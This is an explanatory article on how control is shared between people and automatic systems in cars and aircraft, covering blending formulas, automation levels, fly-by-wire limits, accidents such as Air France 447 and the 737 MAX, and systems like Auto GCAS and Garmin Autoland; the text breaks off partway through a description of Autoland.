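# Sharing control between people and machines in aircraft, rockets and cars, and whether machines should make moral decisions

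## What it means to share control with a machine

People and automatic systems share control of aircraft, rockets and cars. An autopilot holds an airliner's altitude and heading while two pilots monitor it. Cruise control keeps a car's speed steady while the driver steers. Some rockets carry equipment that ends a failing flight without an order from the ground. How control is divided matters most when something happens that the machine's designers did not foresee, or when the person and the machine give the vehicle conflicting commands.

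Control authority is the power to move a vehicle's controls, and to prevail when the person's and the machine's commands conflict. On many airliners, computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, angle and load. Engineers call this envelope protection. A car's automatic emergency braking can act for a second or two without the driver's consent and then return control to the driver. A driverless taxi that cannot find a way through roadworks may request advice from a person elsewhere (remote assistance) while still doing the driving itself. Under supervisory control, a machine steers while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes.

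### The control loop

Steering anything is a loop of four steps: sense, decide, act and check. When a car drifts toward the right-hand edge of its lane, a person or a machine has to detect that the gap between the tires and the painted line is shrinking. The next step is to decide whether to steer back, and by how much, or to do nothing because the driver means to take the next exit. If the decision is to steer back, the steering wheel turns, and another look at the line shows whether the correction worked. Then the loop starts again.

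A driver can do all of this alone. With a lane departure warning, a camera does the sensing and sets off a buzzer, and the driver does the rest. Lane keeping assistance also briefly nudges the wheel when the car nears the line. Lane centring steers continuously. In a driverless car, the machine performs every step.

Checking is hard to assign to either the person or the machine. A lane-centring system measures the car's position many times a second and corrects its own steering, so in one sense it checks itself. But if the system follows a seam of tar instead of the lane line, its measurements will still look normal, and the driver has to notice the error.

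### Blending and switching

A person and a machine can also divide a single step between them. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) used "sharing" for a person and a computer working on the same task at the same time, and "trading" for the two working on it at different times. A computer that shares a task can reduce the person's effort or extend what the person can do. In trading, it can serve as a backup or replace the person altogether.

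The simplest way to share is to blend the two commands:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's, u is the command that reaches the wheels, and a is the human's share, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the car drifts right, the driver steers 2 degrees left and the machine computes 6 degrees left. Then u is 4 degrees when a = 0.5 and 3 degrees when a = 0.75. The driver has full authority when a = 1, and the machine has it when a = 0. As *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, switching is therefore a special case of blending in which a is always either 0 or 1.

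Researchers on powered wheelchairs and other assistive robots used the formula so widely that *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) called it a de facto standard. The hard part is choosing a. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the right value depends on the task, on the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and on how uncertain the machine's plan is. Several of these can change from minute to minute. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixed the share at 0.5 by rule of thumb. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the robot's share rises with its confidence about what the person wants, but it is capped at 0.8 because earlier work had found that people like to keep some control.

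Averaging two sensible commands can produce a terrible one. If a fallen branch lies ahead, and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 10 degrees right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into the branch. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* avoids this by blending the probabilities of different moves instead of the moves themselves, so the vehicle goes either left or right. Few drivers would like leaving that choice to chance, but it is better than hitting the branch.

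In a car, the driver and the machine can also both apply force to the steering wheel, which is called haptic shared control. The driver feels what the machine is doing and can push against it. If software combines their inputs after the wheel instead, the driver may not feel the machine's input. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, reserve the term shared control for tasks that either party could do alone. This excludes warning buzzers and the computer that steadies a military jet too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided. Automatic emergency braking counts as traded control, in which the machine takes over without being asked. The three disagree about which approach suits cars. One argues that haptic sharing keeps drivers involved enough to catch the machine's errors, another that trading does more for road safety. They agree that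 sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

Few experiments have directly compared haptic and traded control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) did so with 24 drivers in a simulator. (Meaningful human control means that a system responds to human reasons and that its acts can be traced to a person who understands them.) The simulated car held 50 km/h while the driver overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, and in every automated run it steered, without warning, toward a motorcyclist. In the haptic version, driver and machine both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the traded version, the machine's authority fell to zero when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, about what a small apple resting on the rim would produce. The machine regained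 authority gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

The more the machine's force opposed their own, the less drivers felt that the car understood what they were trying to do. They also reported feeling less in control when the wheel resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them the way they already wanted to go. The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary.

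### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also devised a ten-level scale for how much of a decision the computer takes over. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the person gets no help at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at 3, and recommends one at 4. At 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. From 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At 10 it ignores the person entirely.

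The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks because it reverses what happens when a person does nothing. An operator who is too distracted or slow to respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

The scale has a single dimension and mostly grades the choice of action. It leaves out who does the sensing and has no obvious number for a driver and a machine turning the same wheel. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed part of this problem by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A lane departure warning, for example, is highly automatic in the first two stages and entirely manual in the others. The researchers proposed that designers judge a combination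 of levels mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

Their four stages match sensing, deciding and acting fairly well, but the model has no separate stage for checking and does not specify who prevails in a disagreement. It also represents the operator as a processor of information. In an exchange with David Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built this way may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that predictions often differ from real operations.

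For cars, the usual scheme comes from an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by the role that person and machine each play:

| SAE level | What the machine does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
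| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not watch, but must respond when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures, for example by pulling over | Need not respond, and need not be in the car |
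| 5 | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, wherever a typical driver could drive | Need not respond, and need not be in the car |

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system in the classification given in *Buzz Buzz* (2026). Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first fully certified level 3 system in 2022, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025). Two such cars may behave identically on the same motorway, but they differ in whether anyone has to watch the road.

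SAE International's levels describe what the manufacturer intends a system to do, not how well it performs. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still, by definition, the one who must respond to a request to take over. The levels also exclude emergency braking and momentary lane keeping assistance, because these features do not drive the car for sustained periods. Since such features can act against what the driver is doing, a car's level reveals little about whether the driver or the system prevails when they conflict.

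SAE International assigns a level to whichever feature is engaged at the time, not to the car. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* criticises the levels as static, when drivers turn features on and off throughout a journey, but that criticism applies better to people who speak of "a level 2 car". SAE also strongly discourages using the word "control" without qualification, which has different meanings in law and engineering.

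### Bainbridge's argument

In a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined something none of these schemes describes: how years of automation affect the person who is left. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever he or she can specify, and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". These tend to be the hard ones: watching for rare faults, and taking over when one occurs. Both need practice that the operator used to get from doing the work that is now automated.

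An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may perform like a novice when taking over. The expert also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge also fades, as does their awareness of the plant's current state. Under manual control, plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

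People also struggle to monitor automatic systems. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a computer has the job because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them.

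The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge suggested that such operators regularly do manual work, or practise on a simulator where manual work was impractical. Neither would help with failures that unfold within a few seconds. The response to those has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom intervene.

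Researchers have measured loss of skill less than the paper's fame suggests. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes manual ability, partly because a proper test would have to control how a group of operators worked over a long period. They describe a 1958 laboratory study in which people returned after a year or two to keeping a model plane level and on target. For the first 15 minutes, they did worse than when they had stopped. Other studies found that people retain this kind of tracking skill well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. On this evidence, lack of practice probably harms people's ability to carry out rarely used emergency procedures more than their ordinary steering. Automation can also improve drivers' awareness of the road if they have a reason to stay attentive.

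### Deciding at the time and deciding beforehand

A moral decision is a choice that sets one person's safety or rights against another's. Unavoidable crashes are the best-known examples, but drivers also make many such choices in ordinary driving. For example, a driver may want to pass a cyclist while a car approaches from the other direction. Moving further out gives the cyclist more room but brings the two cars closer together, so any gap the driver picks divides the risk between the cyclist and the people in both cars. Waiting behind the cyclist delays the driver.

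A human driver decides how close to come to a cyclist at the time, and may hang back if the cyclist is wobbling or is a child. In an automated car, engineers made much of this choice months earlier, when they set a minimum gap or a penalty for coming too close, with no particular cyclist in mind. If the software learned to drive from examples, perhaps nobody typed in a number, but somebody still chose the examples and what to penalise.

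Engineers who decide beforehand can take their time, test the rule and show it to a regulator, which a driver cannot do in the middle of a manoeuvre. But the rule then runs in every car that carries the software, so a poor one can do harm many times, and the engineers could not see the particular situation, such as a child on a bicycle, when they wrote it. A driver can see the situation but may have no time to think about it. SAE International describes a driver's split-second corrections as pre-cognitive or innate. Someone who swerves in half a second has probably not weighed one person's safety against another's, so in the fastest emergencies any weighing has to happen in advance.

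Even if the driver has the last word, somebody must still decide beforehand what the driver has to do to override the machine. In the simulator experiment, the 0.2 newton-metre threshold set how hard a person had to push before their judgement replaced the machine's. George and colleagues note that an automated system may respond more to the driver's immediate reasons or to the more distant reasons of people further up the chain of design and operation. A car that will not exceed the speed limit, however hard its driver presses the pedal, follows the reasons of whoever set the limit, even when the driver is rushing someone to hospital.

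## Aircraft computers that interpret and limit the pilot's commands

In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's inputs go to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus airliners have limits that pilots cannot override by pushing harder on the controls. If an A320 pilot commands a steeper bank than the software allows, the aircraft rolls to the limit and stops there. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners let pilots exceed most limits by using extra force. Both designs depend on accurate measurements of speed and angle, and both behave differently when those measurements fail.

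### From the sidestick to the elevator

An A320 pilot steers with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. When the pilot pulls it back to climb, sensors measure the movement and send an electrical signal to the flight control computers; no cable connects the sidestick to the tail. The A320 has seven flight control computers, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia. Two are elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down.

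In an older airliner, pulling the control column moves the elevators directly, and the same pull has more effect at higher speed. In an A320, the pilot pulls the stick to command a load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g. The load factor is 1 g in steady level flight and rises when the aircraft curves upward. A gentle pull might command 1.2 g. The computer compares this with the accelerometer readings, calculates how far the elevators must move, and sends a signal to the hydraulic actuators that move them. It keeps correcting the elevators as the nose rises and the readings change. When the pilot lets go, the stick returns to the centre, which commands 1 g, and the aircraft holds its new path. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll.

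The autopilot's commands go through the same flight control computers as the pilot's. When the autopilot is on, these computers receive commands from the autopilot's computers instead of from the stick, according to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris.

Traverse and colleagues, engineers at Airbus, also describe how the computers check themselves. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run different software. If the two channels' results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and a standby takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk. Regulators require catastrophic combinations of failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus also installs computers of different designs, in case one fault disables every computer of the same type. This helped on one A320 flight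 when the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated and shut down, because the simpler spoiler elevator computers had different hardware and software.

### The limits of normal law

A control law is the rule a flight computer uses to turn the pilot's input and sensor data into movements of the control surfaces. The A320 flies in normal law unless something has failed. Most of the limits below come from SKYbrary, and the load limits come from *A320 Protections*, a post by AF330 (2015) on a pilots' forum.

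| Quantity | Limit in normal law | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps retracted, +2 g to 0 g with them extended | Gives no more, however far the pilot moves the stick |
| Bank | 67° | Rolls back to 33° if the pilot releases the stick beyond that angle |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (less at low speed), 15° nose down | Stops pitching at the limit |
| Angle of attack | A maximum just short of the stall | Holds the maximum even with the stick fully back, and may apply full thrust |
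| Speed | The maximum operating speed | Raises the nose and weakens the pilot's nose-down commands |

The bank limit corresponds to the load limit. In a level turn, the wings must support the aircraft's weight and also pull it sideways, so the load factor is n = 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle. The load factor is about 1.2 g at 33° and 2.56 g at 67°, which is roughly the highest load factor that normal law permits.

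Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops sharply. This is a stall, and protection against it takes priority over all other protections. As the angle nears its maximum, the stick starts to control angle of attack instead of load factor, and pulling it fully back commands the highest angle the computers allow. A pilot swerving to avoid another aircraft can therefore pull as hard as possible without stalling.

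### Alternate and direct law

The computers need to know the aircraft's speed to enforce a speed limit. An A320 or A330 gets its speed, angle of attack and attitude from three air data and inertial reference units. When all three work, the pilot has full authority inside the protected envelope. If only one works, warnings replace the limits, and if none work, all the protections are lost.

Alternate law is the intermediate stage. The pilot still uses the stick to command a load factor, and the load limit remains, but the pitch limit disappears and the aircraft can stall. SKYbrary's account of the A330 divides alternate law into two versions. A fault in one air data reference or one elevator can trigger the milder version, which keeps the bank limit. Faults in two air data references, or the failure of both engines, trigger the second version, which removes the bank limit and sometimes the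 remaining protections against high speed and high angle of attack.

In direct law the control surfaces simply follow the stick, all protections are lost, the autopilot is unavailable and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand. The A330 enters direct law after losing all three inertial references or all three primary computers. On the A320, the main trigger is two or three inertial reference failures, according to FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for a flight simulator. If all electrical power fails, the pilots still have a mechanical trim wheel and the rudder pedals, which are meant to keep the aircraft level while they restart the computers.

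### Boeing's approach, and the case for each

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, kept the traditional control column and wheel. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, distinguishes envelope limiting, which stops a pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope protection, which only deters the pilot from doing so. The 777 uses envelope protection. If the pilot rolls too steeply, a motor pushes back on the wheel, but the pilot can overcome it by pushing harder. The pilot can also disconnect the primary flight computers with a guarded switch.

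People have long disputed which is safer. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported the arguments of John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union. Rogers pointed out that designers build in a 50% margin above 2.5 g, so the structure should survive about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would willingly accept structural damage to avoid it.

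Evans's example was a China Airlines 747 that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The recovery exceeded 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, but the crew landed in San Francisco. Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have made it descend to keep its speed. That is plausible but can't be tested. Few airline pilots ever practise manoeuvres near 2.5 g, but Lauber also argued that an Airbus pilot facing terrain can pull the stick fully back and immediately get the best available climb without fear of stalling.

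Rogers wanted a button that would add half a g with each press. Such a button would help only at fairly high speed. The greatest load a wing can produce before stalling rises with the square of speed:

n_max = (V/V_s)²

Here V is the aircraft's speed and V_s is its stall speed in level flight. To reach even 2.5 g, the aircraft must fly at about 1.6 times its stall speed. On final approach, at around 1.3 times its stall speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, so a higher load limit would not help the pilot. Lauber objected that an extra half g could push an aircraft on the edge of a stall into one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use the button. But aircraft also hit mountains at higher speeds, and Rogers had a point about those cases.

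*Flight envelope protection* (Airbus, 2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. This supports having the protection more than it supports making it impossible to override, because Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can override it, among the protected aircraft. Newer airliners also differ from older ones in their displays, warnings and engines, so envelope protection may not explain the whole drop.

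### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted "as designed" by rejecting the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverting to a lower control law, which did not protect against a stall. The pilots had to start flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed displays.

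The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned about 90 seconds after the trouble began, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

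The crew knew that the law had changed, since *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that the second pilot acknowledged alternate law on the cockpit recording. The speed displays recovered after short intervals, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, lists among the causes the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. Bainbridge warned about jobs like theirs, in which people get control back only when something has gone wrong.

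Instruments relying on bad data may also have misled the pilots. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display, shows a pilot which way to steer. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that investigators had to reconstruct the bars' movements because the flight recorder had not stored them, so the flight director's role is less certain than the stall itself. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could bring the warning back.

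Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, a pilot's commentary, attributes some of the confusion to years of flying in normal law, in which crews had been taught the aircraft could not stall. It also criticises sidesticks that move independently, because neither pilot can feel the other's inputs. The 777's columns are mechanically linked. Linked controls might have helped the second pilot notice sooner that the other was persistently pulling back, but they would not have restored the speed readings or provided the missing training.

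### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX move the elevators through cables and hydraulics, rather than through a fly-by-wire system like the 777's. The MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, which made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface to which the elevators are attached.

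MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switch on the wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again from the stabiliser's current position. If the pilot undid only part of each movement, the nose was trimmed further down each time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed that safeguard because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling back.

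On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots could override MCAS, but they first had to work out what was moving the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

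Pilots knew about MCAS by 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Soon after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing's procedure instructed. But the engines had stayed at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was now flying too fast for the crew to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft did not recover.

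The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared a redesigned aircraft to fly in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Shutting off is the safe response because a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is right. The pilots then fly without MCAS, which is much better than fighting it, since the aircraft remains controllable. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column alone. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

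### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane lost about 100 feet. The jolt injured 22 of the 124 people aboard, none seriously, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

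The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, citing preliminary information from the US authorities, reports that the event likely happened during a switchover between ELACs. The switchover is meant to keep a failed computer from disturbing the flight. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and mechanics replaced it.

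On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the fix, which for many meant reloading the previous software, L103+. European and US regulators made the fix mandatory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need work, with each requiring three hours of labour at a total cost of $255. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the fix.

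The evidence that radiation caused the computer to malfunction is weaker than the evidence that it malfunctioned. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, explains that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. This conclusion depends on Airbus having considered every possible cause, and nobody has published a recording of a particle hitting the computer.

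The Sun is an especially doubtful cause. SIDC found no solar proton event on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray more likely. The great solar storm that Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* linked to the incident came nearly two weeks later, on 11 and 12 November. This counts against Airbus's explanation of "intense solar radiation", but a particle from elsewhere in the galaxy could equally have flipped a bit.

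It is also odd that new software would make an aircraft vulnerable to particles that have always been there. Daniels, who helped write the industry's software certification standard, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that avionics normally limit the effects of bit flips by using redundant channels, and often by storing three copies of critical values. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, which would explain why going back to L103+ removed the vulnerability.

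The investigation was still open in May 2026. On 8 July, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed approved computers other than those running L103+. The uncommanded pitch-down is established and a fault in ELAC 2 is well supported, but investigators have not yet settled how L104 contributed or whether a particle triggered the fault.

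### Limits built on bad data

In an earlier Airbus incident, a hard limit itself caused a dive. In 2008, a faulty reference unit on a Qantas A330 produced brief spikes in its angle-of-attack data. According to SIDC, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to treat the aircraft as stalling and push the nose down, although the pilots had done nothing that called for protection. More than 100 people were injured. Australian investigators found a software design limitation and considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.

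The usual defence against a faulty sensor is to measure everything several times. The 777's computers take the middle of three readings, so if its radio altimeters show 200, 203 and 500 feet, they use 203 and the faulty reading does no harm. This works when sensors fail separately, but helps little when ice blocks several probes at once, as it did on Air France 447. MCAS originally used only one sensor's reading, so it had no second reading to compare.

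When readings conflict and the computers cannot determine which are right, they can either keep acting on one of them or stop. The original MCAS kept acting, while Air France 447's computers stopped, which avoided false commands but left the pilots with the same unreliable speeds. Boeing's more permissive approach has the same problem. Bartley describes how the 777 also drops its envelope protection after a total loss of air data, and according to SKYbrary, it loses its autopilot too. On JetBlue 1230, by contrast, the pilots never had to take control back from the autopilot, and the suspected error arose inside a computer rather than in a sensor.

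Pilots who lose their airspeed readings can still fly using pitch and engine thrust. Ice in a pitot probe does not affect the inertial sensors that measure pitch, and a known combination of pitch and thrust gives a roughly predictable speed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on this, but neither copilot on Air France 447 called for it.

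## Systems that overrule or replace the pilot in an emergency

Envelope protection keeps an airliner from stalling or banking too steeply, but it does not stop a pilot from flying a steady descent into a hillside. Other systems cover some of the emergencies it leaves out. When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS flies it for a few seconds, then returns control to the pilot. Garmin Autoland flies a small plane for the rest of its journey and lands it. TCAS, which prevents collisions between aircraft, normally gives the pilots orders and leaves the flying to them.

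### Auto GCAS

Crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. These crashes happen when pilots black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with NASA and the US Air Force, and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and later on F-35s.

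Many times during a flight, the computer calculates the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. As long as the path would clear the margin, the computer does nothing, even if the jet is diving steeply. When the path would only just clear it, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is on a safe path.

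How long the computer can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. An aircraft diving at an angle γ and a constant speed v, which pulls n g, loses this much height before it levels out:

h = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Suppose a jet is diving at 30° and 250 metres per second, with its wings already level. It loses about 210 metres in a 5 g pull-up, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and about 800 metres in a 2 g pull-up. Since it is sinking at 125 metres per second, it would have to start the gentler pull-up nearly five seconds sooner. This matters for civil aircraft because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, as LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study of how to bring the technology to light aircraft.

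Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed away. Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same flight adds that the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder.

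The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its three requirements because the jet is in no danger of hitting the ground for almost all of its flying time, so a system that sometimes pulled up by mistake would have many chances to do so. A sudden 5 g climb next to another aircraft could kill people who had been safe. According to a briefing published by NASA, the system may therefore manoeuvre only when there is reasonable certainty that this will not make things worse. The second requirement, not interrupting pilots, helps the system meet the third, because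 pilots can switch it off and probably would if it kept interrupting them. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after the point at which a pilot would have done so.

This order means accepting some crashes. The detailed requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) forbid Auto GCAS from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Boeing made a similar choice when it redesigned MCAS to shut off if its sensors disagree. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually or choose the level of protection. A pilot who can see that the computer is wrong needs to be able to interrupt it, although a disoriented pilot could stop a correct recovery.

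On 2 December 2026, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-16 figure may be out of date, because The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had already reported 12 F-16s saved, along with three F-22s, more than four years earlier. It is also possible that the system saved no more F-16s in that time.

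The F-22 cases show how much a count of saves depends on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force counts three, while Lockheed Martin counts one. The F-22's simpler version has no terrain map and uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. In 2016, an F-22 pilot who had not noticed the jet's rapid descent over the Gulf of Mexico heard the system's warning and pulled up. The Air Force called this a save because the pilot would probably have dropped below the minimum altitude or hit the water without the warning. That seems reasonable, although the system only warned the pilot and never took control.

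More aircraft are getting Auto GCAS. Israel is buying it for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two types of carrier jet. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which engineers first had to adapt. When one of these jets crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked whether Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming it would have, because Auto GCAS relies on data from the jet's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

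### Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, which is no use if the only pilot has had a heart attack. Pilot incapacitation is a common objection to flying airliners with one pilot, but many small planes already fly that way, with passengers who could not land them. Garmin's Autoland is for these aircraft. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* gives three ways to activate it:

- A pilot or passenger activates it by hand.
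- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. It activates if nobody does.
- The aircraft enters its emergency descent mode, which brings it down to thicker air after a loss of cabin pressure. The system then checks for a response, and activates if there is none.

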